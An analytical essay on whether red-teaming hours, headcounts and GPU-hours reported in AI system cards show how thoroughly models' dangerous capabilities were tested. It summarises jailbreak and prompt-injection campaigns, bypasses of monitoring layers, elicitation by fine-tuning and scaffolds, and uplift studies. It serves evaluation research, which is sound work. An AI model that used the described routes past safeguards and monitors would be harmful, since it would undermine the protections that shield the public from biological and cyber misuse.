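# Red-teaming hours and headcount as measures of how thoroughly an AI model's capabilities were tested

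## What testing hours and headcounts report

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They publish the findings in a system card, which often gives the number of hours or people involved in the testing. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output or fail in some other way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August 2025, reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers and experts.

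Dividing the hours by the testers gives an average of about 12.5 hours each, or roughly a day and a half of work, though both totals are rounded minimums. The same total hours could come from 400 people working a day and a half each, or from 40 specialists working 100 hours each and 360 people working under three hours each. These would be very different tests of a rare and difficult skill, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment.

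### What went into the 5,000 hours

The total also combines work on separate subjects. Some of OpenAI's campaigns were research on an internal testing platform, while others tested the safeguards on its API (which lets other developers build the model into their software) or in ChatGPT. The priority topics included violent attack planning, bioweaponization, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or email to hijack a model that reads it). Outside groups did some of the work, including the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan and a team at Microsoft. More detail is available for some campaigns than for others.

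| Campaign | People | Time or volume | What the testers tried to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent attack planning | 25 | not stated | Get planning help, then rate which of two models was safer |
| Prompt injection | two outside groups | two weeks | Hijack ChatGPT through connected services |
| Bioweaponization, two comparison campaigns | not stated | not stated | Draw harmful answers from GPT-5 and an older model |
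| Bioweaponization through the API | 19 | about 380 hours | Find jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI | not stated | 80 hours in one week | Get past the safeguards on the API |
| Gray Swan arena | not stated | 28,367 attempts | Jailbreak the model on bioweapons questions |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | more than 70 | several weeks, almost a million conversations | Probe 18 areas of harm |

Only two rows give hours. They add up to 460, less than a tenth of the 5,000 total, even if FAR.AI's time counts toward that total, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it does. The attack planners and the API biologists account for 44 of the 400 people. Microsoft's 70 were its own staff and may or may not be among the 400. A reader therefore can't tell whether testers spent a few hundred hours on biology or a few thousand.

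Even where the headcount is clear, the result can be hard to interpret. The 25 attack planners had backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement. They gave their requests to both GPT-5's reasoning version and o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and marked the safer answer without knowing which model wrote it. GPT-5 won 65.1% of the comparisons. OpenAI attributes this to how much detail each model gave and to a training method that steers GPT-5 toward safe answers. GPT-5 could have won because it was less capable of helping than o3 or because it withheld more, and the win rate does not show which.

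### Eliciting a capability and testing a safeguard

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, so the tester removes obstacles such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that watch conversations. Safeguard testing leaves these in place and checks whether they work. A failed jailbreak attempt is evidence that the safeguards work, but it is almost no evidence about the model's ability, since the model may be able to produce the answer when the safeguards are removed.

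The simplest way to elicit a model's capabilities is through the prompt. In one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on five scenarios that each required a complete break-in on a simulated network. It ran them with prompts that gave little more than a goal, and again with a rough plan added. The reasoning version of GPT-5 solved none of the five from the goal alone. With the plan, it solved two of the easier ones, though not often.

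A language model by itself only produces text, so testers also put a program around it, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, see the result and act again. In the network exercises, the scaffold let the model run commands on a Linux machine with standard attack software installed.

Repeated sampling means running the same task many times because a model's output varies from one run to the next. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer, failed one of the network scenarios in all 16 of its original attempts. When OpenAI raised the number of attempts to 30 for the GPT-5 card, the same system succeeded once.

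Running the model for longer can matter just as much. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, allowed it 50 turns per challenge, and GPT-5 solved none of the four hard ones. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a much more generous test of a newer model, Astra. Staff asked it to break into a widely used web browser and gave it the source code, debugging tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. They forbade the supervising experts to offer it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. A count of testers would not include these hours of machine time.

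The most invasive way to elicit a model's capabilities is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It can improve a particular skill. Developers also use it to make a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests so that testers can measure capability without safeguards interfering.

Testers need such a version because a refusal and a wrong answer can get the same score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave GPT-5's reasoning version a series of long biology tasks. According to OpenAI, the guarded version refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one task, Fragment Design. A tester with access only to the guarded version would have learned nothing about the model's ability from that task, no matter how many hours they spent on it.

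Refusals also distort scores on ordinary question sets. Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted score is deliberately generous, because Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong, but whether the model crosses the 80% threshold still depends on how refusals are scored.

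However, helpful-only models are an imperfect stand-in for the ordinary versions. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where refusals were rare or absent, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the ordinary version 53.7%. Removing the refusals may have reduced the model's ability, or the two versions, which have different July dates, may have differed in other ways. Running both and keeping the higher score is a sensible precaution, which OpenAI took for Astra on a protein-prediction task.

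After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that practitioners often use "elicitation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Workshop participants also acknowledged that red-teaming had no agreed best practices. CSET suggested that a test of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include a version without them, so that testers can compare the two.

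A figure like 5,000 hours is easy to misread because much of the human effort traceable in the GPT-5 card went into attacking a model with safeguards. In all the bioweaponization campaigns, for instance, a prototype of the monitoring system was switched on. OpenAI based its assessment of GPT-5's biology capabilities largely on other work: question sets about laboratory practice, runs of the helpful-only model, and SecureBio's separate tests. It did not report the size of that work in person-hours.

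Outside evaluators have drawn confidence from more than the time they spent testing. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, spent three weeks testing whether GPT-5 could act dangerously on its own. It also asked OpenAI for background information. OpenAI's answers included an assurance that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR considered this sort of information important to its conclusions. It added that, as models approach worrying levels of ability, testers will need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning.

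OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound and accepts that better prompts, more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. A lower bound shows what testers have seen a model do, but not how much more it could do. The question is whether hours and headcounts, such as 5,000 hours of testing by 400 people, help readers judge how close the tests came to the model's full ability.

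### From person-hours to GPU-hours

Developers were already publishing figures like these in 2023. Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing its model, and OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that it had used more than 50 outside experts. Anthropic's figure was much smaller than later ones, but it covered a single subject, so readers could at least tell what the hours were for.

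Some of the headcounts in more recent cards refer to people who were not testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners in the same sentence as its red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, but those partners gave feedback on real uses of the model. A business that tries a model on its own work has little reason to push it toward pathogen design, so adding the 200 to a count of red-teamers would be a mistake. Similar numbers in the Astra card refer to advisers. Fourteen outside experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI set its thresholds for biology, and 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop on how an attacker might proceed.

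For the jailbreak testing of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI mainly reported computing time. It estimated that one portion of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, or almost 23 years of work for a single chip. The estimate covers only the running of Astra, not the models that attacked it or their helpers, and OpenAI described the total as partial. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards, using both human expertise and automated methods, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI gave neither hours nor a headcount for their work.

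Counting GPU-hours makes sense when programs do much of the attacking, but a GPU-hour is not a fixed amount of effort. OpenAI notes that its newer attack programs, such as GPT-Red, achieve more with the same amount of computing. Its internal red-teamers could also see Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers) and the private policies behind the safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find. Red-teamers probably accomplish much more in an hour with that access than in an hour spent looking only at final answers, so two models could have very different totals even if they were tested equally hard.

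The 200,000 hours also went into attacking safeguards. OpenAI separately found that Astra stays below its Critical threshold in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. That finding is based on four prediction tasks, including one in which the model ranks how readily bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. The hours spent on jailbreaks provide almost no evidence about whether a better scaffold or more fine-tuning would have raised Astra's scores on those tasks.

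## The case that hours and headcounts carry information

The simplest argument for publishing hours and headcounts is that even a crude figure can show that testing wasn't thorough. If a developer reported spending six hours testing a model's biology skills, a reader could conclude that the test was a token one without knowing who the testers were or what tools they had.

Some skills take a minimum amount of time to test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial in which novices tried to teach themselves laboratory work. One task was to keep human cells healthy through three successive transfers to fresh dishes. A two-day test could not show whether a model helps novices do this, however many people took part.

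In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn that if a developer releases a model widely without much effort to elicit its abilities, someone may later discover a technique that brings out more ability than the safeguards were meant to handle. They cite earlier work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times.

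However, this argument can show only that testing was inadequate, not that it was thorough. Six hours is too few, but that doesn't mean 5,000 is enough. And a low count of person-hours shows that testing was inadequate only where people did most of the work, which is becoming less common.

### Matching an attacker's effort

Readers need something to compare a number of hours with before they can call it large or small. Shah and colleagues propose comparing it with an attacker's effort. They define elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, whether by fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing power while the model runs.

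They admit that this leaves the stopping point unclear, because there is always another way to improve a model's score. One cautious rule would be to put in more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker probably would. An hour from a specialist with a helpful-only model and a good scaffold should count for more than an hour from an amateur guessing at prompts. But they think this rule is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They leave open how much effort is right.

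Shah and colleagues suggest that tests of safeguards compensate for an attacker's greater effort by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a weakened version of them. Better access can therefore replace some of the missing hours, but nobody has worked out how many.

In GPT-5's jailbreak campaign on the API, 19 biologists worked for a total of about 380 hours. OpenAI expected that an attacker probing the model for biological help would need weeks or months to cause severe harm. The campaign's total is roughly what one attacker working 40 hours a week could spend in a little over two months, although each tester contributed only about 20 hours.

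Nineteen specialists who share their discoveries probably get further in 380 hours than one attacker would, and the attacker also risks losing the account. But an attacker who works alone for two months can pursue a single idea much further than a specialist with 20 hours. Still, readers need the hours to make this comparison, which puts the campaign's effort in the range of a determined individual's and well short of a large organisation's.

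The comparison works only if the developer specifies which attacker it means. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) examined the safety policies of 12 developers. Several of them promise something close to the DeepMind standard in their policies. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the elicitation it expects from attackers, and Microsoft ties its resources for elicitation to those that attackers would have.

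Few of the policies describe the attacker well enough for anyone to check such a promise. The coding company Magic came closest in 2024, when it described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A tester could try to match that. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe attackers at all. Zhang argues that realism can't be a checkable standard when the attacker is described this vaguely. Even a basic choice, such as whether to give a model five attempts at a task or 100, depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

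*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 set of ratings, was more lenient. It gave Microsoft's policy 75% for justifying that its elicitation matches what attackers could do, but still asked for more detail on the resources Microsoft assumes attackers have and the computing power used for fine-tuning.

Evaluators cannot match some attackers just by testing for longer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, notes that a state could hold data that evaluators don't have, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. It proposes setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a model counts as dangerous before it reaches the level of real concern. Matching an attacker's effort therefore makes most sense when the attacker is an individual or a small group.

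### Hours per finding

Hours are more informative when a developer also reports what the testers found, because a reader can then work out how much effort each finding took. Readers can do this for the API campaign. About half of the 19 biologists had attacked earlier OpenAI models through the API, and OpenAI chose the rest for their backgrounds in computational biology. They had 10 days and a shared Slack channel where they could build on one another's discoveries.

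They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, about one for every 8.2 hours of work. Most of the reports included some prohibited content, but OpenAI judged that only three, or about one for every 127 hours, contained information specific enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon. OpenAI added that its generation monitor, which checks the model's answers before users see them, would have blocked all three.

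FAR.AI's 80-hour test of the API had similarly mixed results. Its testers found several partial weaknesses and one general technique that got past some layers of defence, though using it would have triggered action against the account. They found a possible way past the monitoring system, but it made the answers much worse. They found no jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced good answers.

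| Campaign | What counts as a finding | Findings | Hours per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists, about 380 hours | Any reported jailbreak | 46 | about 8.2 |
| 19 biologists, about 380 hours | A report of practical use to a weapon developer | 3 | about 127 |
| 19 biologists, about 380 hours | A useful report that the monitor would have missed | 0 | none in 380 hours |
| FAR.AI, 80 hours | A general technique that defeated some layers | 1 | 80 |
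| FAR.AI, 80 hours | A high-quality answer past every layer | 0 | none in 80 hours |

A rate means little unless the developer says what it counted. A developer could truthfully say that the biologists needed 8.2 hours per jailbreak, that they needed 127, or that nothing useful would have reached a user. The 8.2-hour figure helps show how quickly skilled people find ways around the model's refusals, but the number of useful answers the monitor would have missed matters more for judging the danger to the public.

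The figure of 127 hours is also very imprecise, because it comes from only three findings. If findings were independent and came at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43 to 614 hours. The biologists were sharing ideas, so their findings weren't independent and the uncertainty is probably greater.

Like other results of safeguard testing, these rates reveal little about capability. The hours per finding would rise if OpenAI made GPT-5's refusals harder to get around, but also if the model knew less about biology. The three useful reports provide some evidence about capability, since GPT-5 had to produce the information for the testers to report it. But they establish only a lower bound, which would be the same whether the testers had needed 10 hours or 1,000.

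Access also affects the rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5's safeguards too, and OpenAI gave it prototypes of the defences and unpublished information, including the monitoring models' reasoning. The institute found several ways around the model's refusals, including one that evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI was patching it when the card came out, and said that developing the attack in practice would have raised many flags and eventually led to a ban. So a better-informed team found the kind of complete bypass that the biologists and FAR.AI had missed in a combined 460 hours. The card doesn't give the institute's hours.

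Counting attempts instead of hours has the same problem. Participants in Gray Swan's public arena produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports in 28,367 attempts, or about one per 102 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58; the other two were grading errors. An attempt may be a more uniform unit than an hour, but these attempts were also aimed at a model with safeguards.

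Hours per finding would be most useful for comparing one model with the next, if the testers, their access and the definition of a finding all stayed the same. A rise from 127 hours per finding to 500 would then suggest that misuse had become harder, whatever the reason. The GPT-5 card gives no comparable rate for an earlier model.

### When the headcount is a sample size

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and the number of participants determines how small a difference it can reliably detect. For a simple comparison of two averages, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

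An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested GPT-4 with 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological weapon, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

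GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the formula implies that the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. OpenAI acknowledged this and attributed the small sample to cost, time and the danger of spreading hazardous information. A reader who knows the headcount can therefore see that the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

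Hours would have been a poor guide here. The median participant took just over three hours, so the study used roughly 300 hours of participants' time, less than the API jailbreak campaign. But the study had a control group and could estimate how much the model helped, which the campaign could not.

The choice of statistical test mattered too. Because OpenAI made many comparisons, it required stronger evidence from each one to reduce false alarms. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The "not significant" verdict was therefore fragile, though picking that test after seeing the data would be bad practice. OpenAI also observed that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm.

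*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 160 people per group, more than six times as many as OpenAI had.

Detecting a larger effect takes fewer people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each was assigned to work either with or without AI, and typically completed a single computing task. Those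 with AI access could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figure of 57 participants is slightly misleading, because the results on written questions come from just ten people who each answered many of them. Such a sample is good for measuring the average benefit across questions, but it is much less informative about how the benefit varies from person to person.

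The trial by Hong and colleagues had a far bigger headcount and a less conclusive result. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models, and offered them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Full attendance would have totaled almost 24,000 hours, nearly five times GPT-5's red-teaming total. Of the 77 people with AI access, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

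The trial had little power to detect a difference in completion because there were only nine successes in total. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it is a much less firm answer than a reader would expect from the headcount alone.

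Uplift studies also measure what participants get out of a model, which can be well below what the model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. Adding more novices would have made the estimate of their score more precise, but would not have brought it closer to the models' score.

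Who takes part also matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists and sometimes have to use a company's own employees, who may be more technically skilled than many real attackers. If the participants don't resemble real attackers, adding more of them makes the result more precise but no more representative.

### Why OpenAI uses many outside testers

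Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say that outside testers help the company discover new risks and test its defences, provide expertise it lacks, and make the assessment more independent. These benefits give OpenAI reasons to want many testers, even though most red-teaming isn't a controlled experiment and so its headcount isn't a sample size.

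Having more testers plausibly helps uncover new risks. People with different jobs, languages and backgrounds try different things, and some will stumble on behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found that look-alikes could get sexual images past its filters. Fifty people who each spend a day with a model may well find more such surprises than two people who each spend a month.

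The two people with a month may do better, though, at finding out how far a model can go in one difficult field. They would also need enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, and suggest that thorough elicitation may require deeper access than external red-teamers usually get. A headcount of 400 is therefore better evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-5 in many areas than that anyone found the limit of its capabilities in biology.

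## The case that they say little about how hard a model was pushed

The argument against relying on hours and headcounts is that they leave out most of what determines a test's result. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Lag* that a published score describes only one test set-up, not what the model can do, unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the performance. They examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that such accounts are often missing. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. A total of hours is even less informative than a score, because it measures only the labor that went into the test.

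### What an hour leaves out

Developers often keep training a model while testers work on it, so some of the hours may be spent on a version that differs from the released one. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. Successive drafts of a single model probably differ less than that, but a reader can't judge the difference without knowing which version the testers had.

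Safeguards can greatly change what a team finds in a given number of hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time its experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A team with 100 hours might find many jailbreaks in the older model and none in the newer one, even if the two were equally capable in biology. Refusals can also hide a capability, as they did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.

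Besides knowing the subject, testers need to know how to get a good answer out of a model. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored below models working alone, even with up to an hour and a half for many of the questions. Their time did help on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, where they scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Hong and colleagues gave the novices in their laboratory trial four hours of training, and suspect that using the models effectively takes more prompting skill than that training provided.

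The scaffold can matter more than hours or headcount. In *Incalmo* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks with a purpose-built scaffold and on 3 with the best earlier system. Testers' own software also limits them. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and found that the ready-made tools run a fixed set of prompts and may miss behaviour that appears only over a long exchange. More flexible tools require programming, so a biologist who can't code may be able to run only the tests that a tool's developers planned for.

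Whether a test finds anything can depend on the number of attempts per question. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) repeatedly tested AI models against the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini on 56%. A tester who ran GPT-4o-mini once would have had a 44% chance of recording a failure, although another run would have taken only minutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which attacks on most models approached a 100% success rate within 10 queries.

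A total also doesn't show how much time each topic received, as was the case for biology in the GPT-5 card, and that time can affect the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI models kept improving over time on most of the question sets, while those with only the internet barely improved, so shorter sessions would have missed part of the models' benefit. But on the longest virology task, the AI group's scores fell slightly over time.

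Testers who share what they learn can find more in the same number of hours. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red worked through ten tasks in sequence, carried lessons from one attempt to the next and chose which task to attack next. Fifty people working alone may spend much of their time discovering the same weakness. But sharing makes testers' attempts less independent, which affects how much a null result can rule out.

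Small shortcomings in a test can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a set-up with nine aspects, each of which preserves 90% of a model's performance. If the losses simply multiply, the test captures only 39% of what the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real losses interact, and that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

### An invented example

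Suppose two teams each spend 500 hours testing whether a company's new model can solve difficult problems in virology. The details below are invented.

| | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early version | The release version |
| Safeguards | On, with 80% of requests refused | Off (a helpful-only model) |
| Testers | 50 science graduates, 10 hours each | 10 virologists trained in elicitation, 50 hours each |
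| Tools | A chat window | Literature search, code and a scaffold |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 20 |
| Time on virology | 100 hours | 500 hours |
| Collaboration | None | A shared log of prompts that worked |

In exercise A, the early version refuses four questions out of five and gets 5% of the rest right, so only 1% of attempts succeed. At half an hour per question, the testers get through 200 questions in their 100 hours and receive two correct answers. If they recognise only one, they will report a success rate of 0.5% and may well dismiss it as luck.

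In exercise B, better tools and prompts raise the success rate to 10% per attempt. The virologists spend five hours on each question, mostly checking answers, so they cover 100 questions. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. They find the model can solve about 88 of the 100 questions.

Both teams could truthfully report 500 hours of red-teaming, and the headcount would make exercise A look more thorough. If exercise B had allowed only one attempt per question, with nothing else changed, it would have solved about 10 problems. If it had kept its 20 attempts but met exercise A's refusals, it would have solved about 33. The figure of 88 assumes a user who can tell which of the 20 answers is right, as the virologists can, so a novice would get less out of the same model.

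### Palisade's two hacking competitions

The most direct evidence on whether hours predict results comes from two hacking competitions in March 2025, in which AI agents competed against human teams. Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, describe them in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Both were capture-the-flag events, in which each challenge hides a piece of text that competitors can reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness.

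The first competition offered 20 challenges over 48 hours. They covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), and an agent could solve all of them without contacting another machine. A team called CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, while a competitor called Imperturbable had spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting the prompts of existing agents. Palisade itself entered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with little more than a prompt for this type of contest. Each of the three entries solved 19 challenges.

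The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, began a week after the first and had 62 challenges, which were more varied. CAI's agent solved 20 and placed 859th out of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to handle.

| Agent | Work behind it | First event, of 20 | Second event, of 62 |
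|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours, using existing agents | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Off the shelf, with a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Built in-house for earlier research | 14 | 2 |

In the first event, a roughly 30-fold difference in hours made no difference to the score. One explanation is that the challenges were too easy for the best agents. Once a model can solve nearly everything with a good prompt, more engineering can add almost nothing, and a 20-challenge test can't show whether CAI's agent was better. The 17-hour effort also relied on a great deal of work by other people, including the developers of Claude Code. Whether to count their time is a matter of definition, but including it would increase the total enormously.

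In the second event, more hours did go with more success, because the challenges demanded something that an off-the-shelf agent lacked. But what the developers had built mattered more than the total hours. A reader would have predicted the Claude Code agent's poor result better from a note that its scaffold couldn't handle external machines than from any number of hours. Fixing that problem might have taken far less than 500 hours, but it probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap, because the agent solved at most five of the roughly 20 challenges that needed no external machine.

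These results come from very few teams. CAI and Palisade were the only AI teams in the second event, so it compares one heavily engineered agent with three that Palisade ran. The developers reported their own hours, which they had spent building agents rather than testing a model. The agents may also have run on different underlying models. In hacking, a computer can check immediately whether an agent has found the hidden text, so a developer can try a change, see whether it helped and try again within minutes. A tester in biology may have to wait for an expert to grade each answer. An hour of elicitation may therefore achieve more in hacking than in biology.

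### Time, skill and success in other tests

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 AI systems on a practice site. Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, while those who failed spent 42. A large total of hours can therefore come from testers who are stuck. The difference doesn't show that extra time made people less likely to succeed, since the clock stopped when they won and the hard challenges took longer.

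Only about 2% of individual attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. Those who automated some of their attempts solved 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand, though part of that difference may come from who chose to automate and on which challenges. In one automated session, a program failed 613 times before it got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database entry. A person working by hand might have made far fewer attempts in the same number of hours and given up. OpenAI's GPT-Red also had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers. *GPT-Red* measures effort in the tokens (pieces of text) that the attacker processes, which have no fixed equivalent in human hours.

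Headcounts hide similar differences. The median user on the practice site made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, or almost 18% of the total. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that a ten-day contest in September 2025 had 504 registrations but only 217 active players. About 98% of the active players completed the introductory task and about 34% completed the final one. An organiser could describe this as a test by 504 people, though only about 74 of them got through the hardest defences.

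*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The number of people who attacked a model was not clearly related to how often attacks on it succeeded. However, this is weak evidence against headcounts, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

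Their results give more support to counting attempts, because for every model the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. But the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so 1,000 attempts would yield about 5 successes on the first and 85 on the second. All these figures concern attacks on safeguards or on a model's instructions, and do not measure how close testers came to the limit of a model's ability.

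An older study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, is closer to the question about biology. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams to plan a fictional biological attack and had experts rate how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two 2023 language models. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member.

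Twelve teams had a similar mix of skills. Mouton and colleagues added three others, including two whose members knew little about biology or language models and one whose members were experts at getting past a model's refusals. In a single scenario with the same language model, the plans received very different scores:

- 1.25 from the team with little relevant knowledge
- 3.24 from the team with the usual mix of skills
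- 5.24 from the team of language model experts

By comparison, among the 12 standard teams, those with access to a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference well within what chance could produce. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

The comparison is rough, because there was only one team of each kind in that scenario. The top-scoring team also started late, and four experts rated its plan instead of eight. Its plan did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, so its skill with language models does not seem to explain its success. The plans therefore reflect the people who wrote them more than the limits of the models, even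 though all the teams had the same cap on hours.

### The case for crowdsourced elicitation

If the choice of approach matters more than the time spent, one remedy is to have many teams try different approaches. Petrov and Volkov propose offering prizes to whoever gets the best performance out of a model. They argue that a single team's assumptions can limit its results, and point to earlier hacking benchmarks on which later researchers scored much higher.

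Petrov and Volkov's own experience supports this. Before the first competition, they used React&Plan, Palisade's in-house agent, to choose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half of them. React&Plan solved 14, and four other agents each solved 19. The prizes cost only $7,500. Competitions that include people also show how hard the challenges are. From the second event, they estimated that AI agents had about a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median human participant an hour.

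However, one of the four agents that solved 19 was Palisade's own Claude Code entry. Palisade could have corrected its estimate without a crowd by trying a second agent itself. Turnout was also unpredictable. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for hacking and none accepted, although CAI came forward uninvited.

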